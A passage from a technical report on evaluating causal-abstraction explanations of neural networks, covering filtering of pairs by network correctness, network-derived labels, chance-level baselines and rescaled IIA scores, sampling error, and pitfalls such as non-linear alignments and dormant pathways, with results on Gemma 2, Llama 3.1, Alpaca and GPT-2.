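The filter also shrinks the sample. If the network answers a fraction *a* of inputs correctly, and its mistakes on the base and source are independent, a fraction *a*² of the pairs remains. Li and colleagues lose few pairs because their networks answer 99.7% of inputs correctly on a logic task and over 98% on a task of matching names to objects. At Gemma 2's 65% accuracy on addition, only about 42% of pairs would remain.

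Accuracy can also vary between the kinds of source within one task. *MIB* reports how often each network correctly answers the original multiple-choice prompts and their edited versions. Its table covers the colour questions and ARC Easy, the easier part of the school science dataset.

| Task and network | Original | Answer moved | Random letters | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 94% | 90% | 98% |
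| Colours, Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 70% | 74% |
| Colours, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 100% | 100% | 52% | 60% |
| ARC Easy, Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 93% | 86% | 85% |
| ARC Easy, Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 78% | 57% | 55% |
| ARC Easy, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 73% | 73% | 26% | 22% |

Qwen answers every original colour question correctly, but only 52% when the options have random letters. It has no trouble when the digits 1 to 4 replace the letters, so the difficulty seems to lie in unusual letter sequences such as E, Z, F, L. On ARC Easy with random letters it scores 26%, which is about chance for four options, so many of the questions that passed the filter there might have passed by luck.

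Filtering pair by pair changes the mix of pairs. The colour test has 50 questions, each with three kinds of source, and this filtering would leave Qwen with 50 pairs that change only the position, 26 that change only the letters and 30 that change both. The share of letter-only pairs would fall from 33% to 25%, which would also lower the position score for doing nothing in a pooled average. *MIB* avoids this shift by weighting the three kinds equally, but the 26 letter-only pairs then count for as much as the 50 position-only pairs, and each of the 26 moves the overall score by 1.3 points.

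### How filtering changes the score

The inputs that remain after filtering for correct answers may also be easier to explain. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied this problem in a different kind of test, where they edited a step in a language model's written reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed accordingly. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, GLM-5.3 scored 7.4 points higher when they counted only the problems it had originally answered correctly. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 43% of this gap, and the rest remained unexplained.

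Their formula for the gap is an algebraic identity, so it also applies to swaps. Let *S* be 1 if a swap succeeds and *K* be 1 if the pair passes the filter, with both 0 otherwise. Then

$$
\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{kept}}-\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{all}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,K)}{P(K=1)}=P(K=0)\,\big(\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{kept}}-\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{dropped}}\big).
$$

The filter therefore changes IIA most when it removes many pairs and swaps succeed much less often on those pairs than on the rest. Alpaca's IIA is 0.88 on the prompts it answers correctly and 0.71 on the remaining 15%, so the formula gives a gap of 2.6 points, close to the reported 2 points.

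Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case when the right response to the edit is known. For swaps, however, the correct answer may be the wrong label for an input that the network gets wrong. A higher score after filtering could mean that the filter removed misleading labels or inputs on which the explanation fails. Telling these apart requires labels that remain valid when the network makes a mistake.

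### Reading the expected answer from the network

Muratore and Mathis obtain such labels from the network itself. As before, the tester writes the list of possible answers and the *transport rule*, which specifies how a swap should change the network's preferences among those answers. The preferences themselves come from the network, whose weights stay fixed.

For a prompt *x* with possible answers *o*₁ to *o*ₖ, let *p* be the network's probability for an answer. The *reading* *q* rescales the probabilities of the listed answers so that they add up to 1:

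$$
Z(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p(o_i\mid x),\qquad q_i(x)=\frac{p(o_i\mid x)}{Z(x)}.
$$

Suppose the network gives C a probability of 0.70 and X, P and A 0.05 each. Then *Z*, the total probability the network gives to the list, is 0.85, and the reading is (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06).

For a full swap of the variable, the expected reading τ on the base is simply the source's reading:

$$
\tau=q(s).
$$

The reading refers to positions in the list, so we can transfer it between prompts that use different letters. In the opening example, the source's reading is highest for the third option, so the expected answer on the base is the letter of its third option, P, and the swap now counts as a success.

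Sometimes a swap should do nothing, as when the tester moves a city's continent into a prompt that asks for its language. Muratore and Mathis handle this with a switch γ, which is 1 if the base prompt asks about the swapped attribute and 0 if it doesn't:

$$
\tau=\gamma(b)\,q(s)+\big(1-\gamma(b)\big)\,q(b).
$$

When γ is 0, the expected reading is the base's own, including any mistake in it.

The method needs a prompt whose answer reveals the variable's value. RAVEL's Wikipedia sources contain no question, so Muratore and Mathis run a separate query about the attribute to get the network's answer for the source. The price task would need a similar query, because the answer No doesn't reveal whether the network treated the amount as above the lower bound. A direct question could reveal this, but the network might compute its answer differently.

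### The science-question experiment

Muratore and Mathis tested network-derived labels on ARC Easy, where writing an algorithm for the answer would require a model of school science. They trained 16-dimensional subspaces at the last token in layer 17 of Gemma 2, using all 2,241 training questions. The network answered 79.7% of these correctly. They then tested the subspaces on 589 pairs of new questions, including 111 pairs in which the network had answered the source question incorrectly.

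They compared four training targets. The first was the network's full probability distribution over the four options. The second kept the probability of the network's top answer and spread the rest evenly over the other three options. The third put all the probability on the network's top answer, and the fourth put it all on the correct answer. The first two columns of results show how often the swap made the network give the answer it gives on the source input, whether or not that answer is correct. The last column shows the score on *MIB*'s filtered pairs, with correct answers as labels.

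| Training target | All 589 pairs | 111 pairs with a wrong source answer | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 94.8% | 85.9% | 70.03% |
| Top answer with its probability | 95.2% | 84.7% | 69.95% |
| Top answer only | 92.9% | 79.3% | 68.27% |
| Correct answer | 92.4% | 72.1% | 71.45% |
| No swap | 25.6% | 30.6% | – |

The choice of training target affects the score mainly on pairs whose source the network got wrong. On the 478 pairs whose source it answered correctly, training on the full distribution and training on correct answers both score about 97%. On the other 111 pairs, training on the full distribution scores 13.8 points higher, a difference of about 15 pairs.

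Even the subspace trained on correct answers transferred the network's wrong answer 72.1% of the time, compared with 30.6% without a swap. About a fifth of its training labels contradicted the network's own answer, so this is good evidence that the site carries the network's own answer and not just the correct one.

Most of the benefit of the full distribution comes from keeping the network's confidence. Adding the top answer's probability to the target raised the score on the 111 pairs from 79.3% to 84.7%, and using the full distribution added only 1.2 points more. On training questions that Gemma 2 answered correctly, it gave its top option an average of only 78% of the probability across the four options, so a target that puts all the probability on one option misrepresents the network's state even when that option is correct.

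### Why the benchmark ranks the targets differently

Training on correct answers scores lowest on the 111 pairs but highest on the benchmark, where it beats training on the full distribution by 1.42 points. The choice of labels alone can cause such a reversal. On the 589 pairs, a subspace that always transferred the network's own choice would score 100% with the network's answers as labels but 81% with the correct answers. These two scores would be swapped for a subspace that always transferred the correct answer.

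The benchmark also uses different pairs. Its filter removes sources that the network gets wrong, and those are the sources on which training on the full distribution had its advantage.

Muratore and Mathis say that the reversal is expected of a score that rewards correct answers. But on filtered pairs the network's answers are also correct, so the two kinds of test label agree, and any advantage must come from training. Training on correct answers may plausibly favour information that points to the right option, even when the network doesn't act on it. That information would help on every filtered pair, where learning to transfer the network's mistakes would be no use. But the lead is small, about the size of the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.4 points).

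In a related experiment on the colour questions, filtering the training prompts made little difference. When Muratore and Mathis also trained on the 57 prompts that Gemma 2 had answered wrongly, the benchmark score fell from 90.2% to 89.3% with the full distribution as the target. With a single option as the target, it fell from 88.6% to 87.6% when that option was the correct answer and to 86.4% when it was the network's top answer. The test pairs were still filtered, so these results don't show whether the subspaces work on inputs the network gets wrong.

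### When the network's answers make poor labels

The tester must be able to list the possible answers. This is easy when the answers are four option letters, but an abstract variable may have no short, clear list that covers most of the network's probability. A target read from the network is also only as informative as the network's distribution over that list.

The difficulty appears in RAVEL, where Muratore and Mathis used one list of every country, continent and language in the benchmark, and the network often spread its probability over many entries. For the continent, the top entry was correct on only 43.8% of prompts. At the best layer, their method trailed DAS for all three attributes in both networks, by 5 to 7 points in Gemma 2 and 1 to 6 in Llama 3.1. They attribute this to the spread-out probabilities. When the correct answer is known and the network reliably gives it, the causal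 model's label is the clearer training target.

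## Chance-level baselines and what they correct

An IIA of 75% can be strong evidence for an alignment on one set of pairs and almost no evidence on another, whichever labels the tester uses. To distinguish these cases, the tester needs *baselines*, which are the scores expected on the same pairs if rival explanations were true. Each baseline sets a *floor* that the alignment's score must exceed.

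| Baseline | Expected score | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1 − *p* | The swap changed nothing |
| Random subspace of equal dimension | Close to 1 − *p* if the subspace is small | Any swap of this size does as well |
| Full-vector swap near the output | Share of pairs whose label equals the source's answer | The swap copied the source's finished answer |
| Guessing among *k* answers | 1/*k* | The swap made the network answer at random |
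| Always giving the commonest label | That label's share of the pairs | The swap pushed the network towards one answer |
| Same search on an untrained network | No formula | The search created the effect |
| Same search with shuffled labels | At most the commonest label's share | The search memorised its training pairs |

Here *p* is again the share of label-changing pairs, and the value 1 − *p* holds if the network answers every base correctly. The no-edit baseline takes the least computation, because the tester can count label-changing pairs without running the network. The last two baselines take the most, because the tester has to repeat the whole search for an alignment.

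Shuffling the labels among the pairs breaks their connection to the base and the source. A search can still memorise its training pairs, but on new pairs with shuffled labels its expected accuracy is

$$
\sum_y P(\text{output}=y)\,P(\text{label}=y)\;\le\;\max_y P(\text{label}=y),
$$

so no alignment can be expected to beat a constant answer.

### How much a random subspace moves

For the random-subspace baseline, the tester uses the ordinary swap formula but draws the subspace at random. If the subspace has a fraction *f* of the vector's dimensions, then on average

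$$
\mathbb{E}\,\lVert WW^{\top}(h_s-h_b)\rVert^2=f\,\lVert h_s-h_b\rVert^2 .
$$

Gemma 2's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, so a random 16-dimensional subspace has *f* = 1/144, and swapping it typically moves the activation by one twelfth of the distance between base and source. A change that small rarely changes the answer. On the multiple-choice position test, Muratore and Mathis measured 33.3% for such a subspace, the same as for no edit.

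A large random subspace can have a much greater effect, especially near the output, where the network's answer depends almost linearly on the vector. Suppose the network prefers the base's answer by a margin *m* on the base, and the source's answer by the same margin on the source. After swapping a random subspace that covers a fraction *f* of the vector's dimensions, the expected margin in favour of the base's answer is (1 − *f*)*m* − *fm*, which is negative when *f* exceeds one half. Swapping random subspaces that cover most of the vector would therefore start to produce the source's answer, so the random subspace must have the same dimension as the one under test.

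A full-vector swap is the limiting case, with *f* = 1. At the last token of the last layer, it gives the source's answer, which is the right label on every pair in the multiple-choice letter test but on only a third of pairs in the position test. In earlier layers, the score has no formula and can be lower than with no edit. When Muratore and Mathis used letters in the source and digits in the base, copying the whole vector gave the predicted digit on 7.3% of pairs, compared with 32.0% without a swap.

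### Controls in the DAS and Alpaca studies

In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues tested the method on untrained networks, which get half of the shape-comparison answers right by chance. DAS could not raise IIA above chance when the hidden layers were small, but IIA rose when they were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because DAS had more random structure to search through.

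Geiger and colleagues take this as a check that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. That interpretation is fair for the small networks in their main experiment, which had 16 or 32 units per layer. But the rise in wide networks is a reason for caution with language models, whose vectors have thousands of dimensions.

They also ran the same search in the same trained network for a different variable, the identity of the first shape. In the first layer, DAS reached 1.00 for the two relations between shapes, but never more than 0.52 for the first shape's identity. If DAS could fit any variable in this network, both scores would have been high. A search restricted to groups of individual neurons reached only 0.60 for the two relations. The gap between 0.60 and 1.00 shows what the learned rotation adds, but 0.60 isn't a chance level.

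Wu and colleagues ran more of the baselines on Alpaca. For the causal model that checks both price bounds, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered IIA from 0.83 to 0.53 at one of the best sites. They also included the token just before the amount, a site that can't hold the result of either check because Alpaca processes text from left to right and hasn't reached the amount yet.

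The most informative control was a search on an untrained LLaMA-7B, which has Alpaca's architecture but random weights. It almost never answers yes or no, so it gets nearly 0% of the prompts right. Yet DAS found subspaces at individual tokens with an IIA of up to 69%. Always giving the most common label scores 66%, so the search had mostly learned to push the network towards one of the two words, which it could do equally well with "dog" and "give".

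The IIA of the alignment found in the untrained network also fell to 0% when Wu and colleagues changed the prompts, and when they tested it in another untrained network with different random weights. Alpaca's alignments scored 0.95 with a new price bracket and 0.83 with irrelevant text in front of the instructions, both close to its ordinary accuracy on those prompts. These differences between the trained and untrained networks are much larger than the one between 0.83 and 69%. Neither study's calibration includes shuffled labels, but the "dog" and "give" test serves a similar purpose, since those words are unrelated to prices.

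### Measured floors

*MIB* compares methods for finding causal variables without reporting a no-edit or random-subspace score, although its separate comparison of circuit-finding methods includes random circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* also omits both scores. In 2026, Muratore and Mathis measured random-subspace scores by swapping random subspaces at *MIB*'s sites, with the same dimensions that DAS uses there. For Gemma 2, averaged over layers, these scores agree closely with the floors implied by the design of the pairs.

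| Variable | Derived score for no edit | Measured score for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | about 25% | 26% |
| Position of the correct option | 33% | 33% |
| Country | 50% plus collisions | 50% |
| Language | 50% plus collisions | 55% |
| Continent | 50% plus collisions | 61% |
| Letter of the correct option | close to 0% | 19% |

If the random swaps changed no answers in the city tests, the scores above 50% imply that base and source share a continent on about 22% of the continent prompts, a language on about 10% of the language prompts, and a country on almost none of the country prompts.

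The floors barely depend on the network. Llama 3.1's floors are 62%, 51% and 56% for continent, country and language, each within a point of Gemma 2's, and both networks have a floor of 26% for the carry. We should expect this if the random swaps do almost nothing, because the floor then depends on the pairs.

The letter is the exception. An unedited network almost never gives the source's letter, but random subspaces scored 19% on average and 28% at the best layer. Random swaps evidently do change answers here, possibly because DAS uses a larger subspace for this variable. Subtracting only the no-edit score would credit DAS with successes that a random subspace also achieves.

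### Rescaling the score

Scores with different floors are easier to compare after rescaling:

$$
\text{rescaled score}=\frac{\mathrm{IIA}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}} .
$$

The result is 0 at the floor, 1 at perfect accuracy and negative below the floor. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, has the same form. Kappa's chance level comes from how often each rater uses each category, whereas the floor here comes from a specific rival explanation.

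When the floor is the no-edit score, the formula has a direct interpretation. Substituting the split of IIA into label-changing and label-preserving pairs gives

$$
\frac{\mathrm{IIA}-(1-p)}{p}=A_{\text{change}}-\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big(1-A_{\text{preserve}}\big).
$$

The rescaled score is the accuracy on label-changing pairs, minus a penalty for answers that the swap changed but should have left alone. For example, DAS at layer 17 of Gemma 2 scores 92.8% on the label-changing position pairs and 89.5% on the label-preserving ones, and *p* is two thirds. The rescaled score is therefore 0.928 − 0.5 × 0.105 = 0.88. Rescaling the overall IIA of 91.7% gives the same result.

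The next table applies the formula to *MIB*'s results for Gemma 2, averaged over layers, with the random-subspace scores as floors. The rescaled figures were calculated for this report from rounded published scores, and neither *MIB* nor *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports them.

| Variable | Floor | DAS | DAS, rescaled | Full vector | Full vector, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 19% | 95% | 0.94 | 61% | 0.52 |
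| Position | 33% | 77% | 0.66 | 44% | 0.16 |
| Continent | 61% | 75% | 0.36 | 48% | −0.33 |
| Language | 55% | 62% | 0.16 | 45% | −0.22 |
| Country | 50% | 57% | 0.14 | 49% | −0.02 |
| Carry | 26% | 31% | 0.07 | 29% | 0.04 |

DAS has similar raw scores for position and continent, at 77% and 75%, but after rescaling, its score for position is almost twice as high. The gap between country and carry shrinks from 26 points in the raw scores to 0.07 after rescaling. On average over the layers, DAS finds very little for either country or carry.

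The full-vector swap scores below the random subspace for all three city attributes, so compared with doing nothing, it must have made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. If the full-vector swap were the only baseline, DAS would appear to lead by 27 points for the continent, but its lead over a random subspace is 14 points.

*MIB* describes Gemma 2's carry results as "at chance" without giving a chance level. With a floor of 26%, that description is roughly accurate for DAS, which scores 31% on average and 35% at its best layer. But a method that selects principal components of the activations reaches 44% at its best layer, or 0.24 after rescaling, which is weak but better than a random swap would score.

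The most relevant floor can be higher than the random-subspace score. In Llama 3.1, DAS reaches 65% for the carry at its best layer. With the random floor of 26%, this rescales to 0.53, which measures the improvement over a swap of random content. A full-vector swap reaches 45% at its best layer. Using that as the floor lowers the score to 0.36, which measures what DAS gains by selecting a part of the vector. An alignment should beat both floors, so the higher one gives the more cautious estimate.

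The formula also assumes that a perfect alignment would score 100%. That is reasonable for *MIB*, which drops the inputs that the network gets wrong, but Alpaca answers only 85% of the price prompts correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore set the top of the scale in their heatmaps at task accuracy. With the random-rotation score as the floor and task accuracy as the ceiling, the model that uses the whole price bracket gets (0.72 − 0.60)/(0.85 − 0.60) = 0.48, and the model with only the lower-bound check gets (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.85 − 0.50) = 1.14. A value above 1 is possible because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake Alpaca would otherwise have made. With 1 as the ceiling, the two scores are 0.30 and 0.80, so the lower-bound check is the better hypothesis under either ceiling.

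### Floors since the shared task

One team submitted all of the shared task's entries for finding causal variables, adding non-linear functions to DAS. The simpler of its two methods passes the features through a single non-linear function. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports large gains for the team on the city attributes in Llama 3.1. If the floors that Muratore and Mathis later measured also apply to these scores, the gains look even larger after rescaling.

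| Attribute | Floor | DAS | Non-linear method | DAS, rescaled | Non-linear, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 62% | 75% | 84% | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Country | 51% | 58% | 70% | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Language | 56% | 63% | 72% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

For the country, a raw gain of 12 points almost triples the margin over the baseline. But these baselines only account for what a random linear subspace can do. A more flexible method may also find alignments in a random network that DAS can't, so it needs its own untrained-network baseline. The shared task's organisers accept that more controls are needed to show that such methods isolate variables already in the network.

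Later work has begun to report floors. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* gives random-subspace scores for all of the benchmark's variables and no-edit scores for several. On Gemma 2, its own method averages 68% for the continent, 54% for the country and 59% for the language, but these scores rescale to only 0.18, 0.08 and 0.09 against these floors.

### When doing nothing scores 100%

Rescaling fails if the floor is 100%, because the formula then divides by zero. This happens in indirect object identification, the earlier task about Mary, John and the apple. One variable in that task is which name is repeated, which *MIB* calls the subject token. Reversing it never changes the predicted answer, so an unedited network scores 100% and the best possible alignment can only match that score. The position of the repeated name changes in two of the benchmark's three kinds of pair, so an unedited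 network scores 33.3% for that variable.

*MIB* therefore scores the task by the squared error in the logit difference, where lower is better. Muratore and Mathis measured this error and IIA in GPT-2 small, at a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) already known to matter for the task.

| Swapped | Position: error | Position: IIA | Subject token: error | Subject token: IIA |
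|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.19 | 33.3% | 5.39 | 100.0% |
| Random subspace | 5.87 | 40.5% | 3.69 | 99.4% |
| Whole output of the heads | 2.45 | 77.2% | 2.82 | 95.7% |
| Subspace found by DAS | 2.27 | 79.0% | 2.93 | 98.8% |

Every swap of the subject token gives a lower IIA than no swap. The error shows that the swaps move the logits towards the prediction, but it should also be compared with baselines, because a random subspace achieves 74% of DAS's reduction in error for the position and 69% for the subject token.

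DAS also has little advantage over copying the heads' whole output. It is 1.8 points ahead on IIA for the position and slightly behind on error for the subject token. *MIB* reports an error of 2.08 for DAS on the subject token, which would put DAS clearly ahead, but Muratore and Mathis could not reproduce that figure. The choice of heads seems to account for most of the performance, because different heads already carry the two signals. These results are therefore better evidence for where the signals are than for the subspaces DAS found.

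### Sampling error and the best of many tries

A small test can make a score look clearly different from its floor by luck. Gemma 2's multiple-choice position test has 122 pairs, so one pair is worth about 0.8 points. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of an accuracy *A* on *n* pairs is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}} .
$$

A score of 90% on 122 pairs has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the 95% margin is about 5 points either way. Comparing two methods on the same pairs is more precise, because both are tested on the same easy and hard cases, but a lead of one or two points is still a difference of only one or two pairs.

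Rescaling with the no-edit floor divides the error by *p*, the fraction of pairs whose label changes. Each additional wrong pair therefore lowers the rescaled score by 1/(*np*), or one divided by the number of label-changing pairs. A thousand random pairs from the five-input conjunction contain only about 31 label-changing pairs, so an IIA of 98% rescales to 0.36, with a 95% margin of roughly ±0.28. The alignment could be almost useless or fairly good, even though 98% on a thousand pairs looks precise.

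Selecting the best of several results also biases the score upward. *MIB* reports the best layer as well as the average. Geiger and colleagues report the best of three training runs, as do Wu and colleagues. If 26 layers had equally good alignments with independent errors, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true value. With 122 pairs and a true accuracy of one third, that is more than 8 percentage points. In practice, the layers are tested on the same pairs, so their errors are not independent and the effect is usually smaller.

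If a tester reports the best layer for DAS, the baseline should also come from its best layer. In the letter test on Llama 3.1, random subspaces average 16% across layers but score 31% at the best one, so the DAS result should be compared with 31%. Choosing the layer on separate validation pairs would keep the selection from inflating the score.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a case of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. The paper argues that researchers should test interpretability findings against explicit alternatives, starting with a network that has the same architecture but random weights. Less drastic alternatives include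 randomising one block of the network or using a checkpoint from partway through training. These keep some of the trained structure, so they are harder to beat and help show which part of the training a result depends on.

### Alignment methods that can fit anything

DAS can only rotate the activation vector before swapping some of its coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network, which can also bend and stretch the activation space. After the swap, the inverse network converts the result back into an activation vector.

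They prove that if this transformation can be arbitrarily complex, then under certain assumptions *any* algorithm for a task matches *any* network that solves it, with a perfect IIA. The assumptions include that every input produces a different activation at every layer, and that each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. In effect, a sufficiently complex transformation can encode which base and source went into a swap and map them to an activation that gives the required label, so the alignment can supply the algorithm even if the network doesn't implement it.

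The theorem shows only that such a transformation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. In an untrained network for the shape-comparison task, the most complex transformations reached more than 80% IIA. With the usual floor of 50%, that rescales to more than 0.6, which is a respectable score even though the network has learned nothing. For indirect object identification, they used Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training, and a causal model with one variable for the order of the names. The alignment reached 100% IIA in untrained models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

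These scores come from held-out pairs, so a held-out test alone doesn't expose the problem. Running the same search on an untrained network does, but that baseline is 100%, so no trained network can score higher. The baseline therefore shows that the test is uninformative, but not whether the trained network uses the variable.

Restricting the alignment makes the test informative again. In the largest Pythia model, a linear alignment came close to a perfect score only after full training, and its IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task. The most complex alignment scored almost perfectly throughout training. But a linear alignment can miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, and one response was to measure how well a probe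 can learn arbitrary labels. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts later applied that control to causal abstraction in *CausalGym* (2024).

### Swaps that work through another pathway

Swapping even a linear subspace can produce the right label in a misleading way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a swap can activate a dormant pathway, one that is inactive in ordinary runs, and so make the network behave as if a variable had changed.

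A two-number site is enough to show how. Suppose that the first number is 1 or −1 and tracks the variable, but later layers ignore it. The second number is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but later layers would respond to it. The network actually gets the variable from elsewhere, as a signal *z* of 0.5 or −0.5, and answers yes if *z* plus the site's second number is positive. Take a base with activation (−1, 0) and *z* = −0.5, and a source with activation (1, 0). Swapping the diagonal direction between the two numbers gives

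$$
h_{\text{new}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The second number is now 1, so the sum is 0.5 and the answer changes from no to yes, as the causal model predicts. The swap also works in the other direction, and it changes nothing when base and source agree. IIA is therefore 100% at a site that plays no part in the network's ordinary answers.

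The no-edit baseline scores only 1 − *p*, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A full-vector swap does in this example, because it gives (1, 0), which leaves the second number at 0 and the answer at no. If swapping a subspace works but swapping the whole vector containing it does not, the tester should suspect a dormant pathway. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a full-vector swap can also fail by moving other variables along with the right one.

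Researchers disagree about how often this matters in practice. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues observed to how those subspaces were trained and evaluated. Their objection is about which cases count as illusions and how common they are, so a high IIA still isn't evidence about the pathway. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace swaps, but they ask for additional evidence that the network uses the subspace.

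## What results pair by pair show that the average hides

An alignment can beat every baseline and still fail on a fifth of swaps, and IIA doesn't show which ones. The failures may be spread evenly over the inputs or all involve inputs of one kind that the network handles differently. Li and colleagues distinguish these cases by looking at the result for every pair.

### A graph of interchangeable inputs

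Li and colleagues take inputs that the network answers correctly and swap the candidate site between every pair, in both directions. They *join* two inputs if both swaps give the causal model's label. The results form a graph with inputs as points and joins as lines.

The share of joined pairs, *J*, is stricter than IIA, because a single failure keeps two inputs apart. Each unjoined pair has one or two failed swaps, so

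$$
J\;\le\;\mathrm{IIA}\;\le\;\tfrac12(1+J).
$$

The method then searches the graph for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are joined. Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, so the search approximates it. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding the input that leaves the share of joined pairs highest, until any addition would push the share below 98%. It keeps the largest group found, removes those inputs and searches the rest. The inputs left at the end form their own group.

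Finally, Li and colleagues train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, using either properties chosen by hand or sparse-autoencoder features of the activation at the site. If the classifier sorts new inputs correctly, the groups reflect a real difference between inputs and not an accident of the sample.

### How the logic task splits

Their worked example is a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to judge sequences of six tokens. Three facts about the sequence matter, each true half the time: *o*₁ (the third and fifth tokens differ), *o*₂ (the first and sixth differ) and *o*₃ (the second and fourth match). The right answer is

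$$
o_5=(o_1\land o_2)\lor o_3 .
$$

Li and colleagues deliberately begin with a causal model that contains only the answer, *o*₅. As expected, DAS aligns it almost perfectly at the final position. DAS also finds an earlier site with an IIA of about 0.78, which could be mistaken for a somewhat noisy copy of the answer.

The following percentages are this report's own calculation, not figures from Li and colleagues. Write *o*₄ for "*o*₁ and *o*₂", which is true for a quarter of inputs. The answer is then true with probability 1 − ¾ × ½ = 5/8. Moving *o*₅ makes the label equal to the source's answer, so leaving the network alone succeeds whenever base and source have the same answer:

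$$
\left(\tfrac58\right)^2+\left(\tfrac38\right)^2=\tfrac{17}{32}\approx 53\%.
$$

Now suppose that the site carries only *o*₃. After the swap, the network combines the source's *o*₃ with the base's *o*₄. If the source's *o*₃ is true, the output and the label are both true. If it is false, they match only when base and source agree on *o*₄. The score is

$$
\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac14\right)^2+\left(\tfrac34\right)^2\right]=\tfrac{13}{16}\approx 81\%.
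$$

A site that carries one ingredient of the answer would therefore score slightly higher than the 0.78 that DAS found. Sorting the swaps by *o*₄ makes it easier to tell the possibilities apart.

| *o*₄ in base and source | Share of swaps | Nothing moves | Only *o*₃ moves | Only *o*₄ moves | *o*₅ moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False in both | 56% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| True in both | 6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
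| Different | 38% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| All swaps | 100% | 53% | 81% | 63% | 100% |

The graph divided the same way, into a group where *o*₄ was false and a group where it was true. Swaps succeeded far more often within each group than between them. Classifiers could predict a new input's group from the truth values of *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃, or from the autoencoder features. Li and colleagues concluded that their causal model was missing a variable and added *o*₄. DAS then found a nearly perfect alignment for *o*₄ at a different site.

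However, half of the apparent support for this split is uninformative. Whenever *o*₄ is true, *o*₅ is also true, so every swap within that group preserves the label, and a network would score 100% there without any intervention.

The evidence comes from the rest of the table. Where *o*₄ is false, a swap that changes nothing scores only 50%, so high accuracy means that the swap transfers *o*₃. Low accuracy between the groups rules out a site that carries the whole answer, because swapping such a site would give high accuracy throughout the table. Li and colleagues also searched for each variable separately and found *o*₃ at this same site.

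They then repeated the procedure on an earlier, weaker site for *o*₄ and found a group in which *o*₁ was always false. That makes *o*₄ false as well, so the swaps in this group also preserve the label. This second split is hard to interpret. If *o*₁ is always true in the other group, high accuracy there would require the site to supply the source's *o*₂, but the separate search found *o*₁ at this site. The nearly perfect alignment for *o*₄ is better evidence that the network combines *o*₁ and *o*₂ before adding *o*₃, because leaving the network unchanged scores only 81% for that variable.

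### Dense groups in which nothing has to move

The problem with the *o*₄-true group is general, because a swap with no effect joins two inputs whenever the label stays the same in both directions. A search for densely joined groups will therefore tend to collect inputs that share one value of the variable. A tester can check for this by computing the no-edit score separately for each group.

Checking individual pairs changes the meaning of Li and colleagues' factual-recall result. They used multi-task DAS to look for a subspace in Llama 3.1 that represents a city's language. IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were joined. The search found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, with about 98% accuracy within each, while the group of remaining cities had very low accuracy. Li and colleagues infer that the subspace distinguishes a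 few major languages but doesn't represent language in general.

But every pair within one language is a collision, so making no swap would score 100% in both single-language groups, slightly more than the swaps did. An ineffective swap would also produce much the same graph, because it would join two cities only if they shared a language, and the most common languages would form the largest groups. The subspace may therefore have hardly any effect on the answer. A tester could check this by counting how often the failed swaps between languages left the base's answer unchanged.

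The classifier predicted a city's group with 90% accuracy, which shows that the activations contain information about the city's language, but not that swapping the subspace moves that information.

The entity-binding result holds up much better. Each prompt contained ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The hypothesis was that a small Gemma 2 model finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement. Li and colleagues swapped the whole vector at the last token in layer 15 between 512 prompts, and only 24% of pairs were joined. By the inequality above, IIA could be from 24% to 62%.

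The search put most questions about the first three statements and the last one in the well-explained group, and most questions about the middle six in the other. *Mixing Mechanisms* had already found this pattern by plotting success against position, but the graph showed it without anyone choosing to examine position. In that paper's lists of 20 items, position alone accounted for only about 20% of the network's answers in the middle.

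Li and colleagues then sorted prompts with two classifiers and measured the swaps within the well-explained group.

| How the classifier sorts prompts | IIA within the group | Pairs joined |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the relevant statement | 90% | 81% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 98% | 97% |

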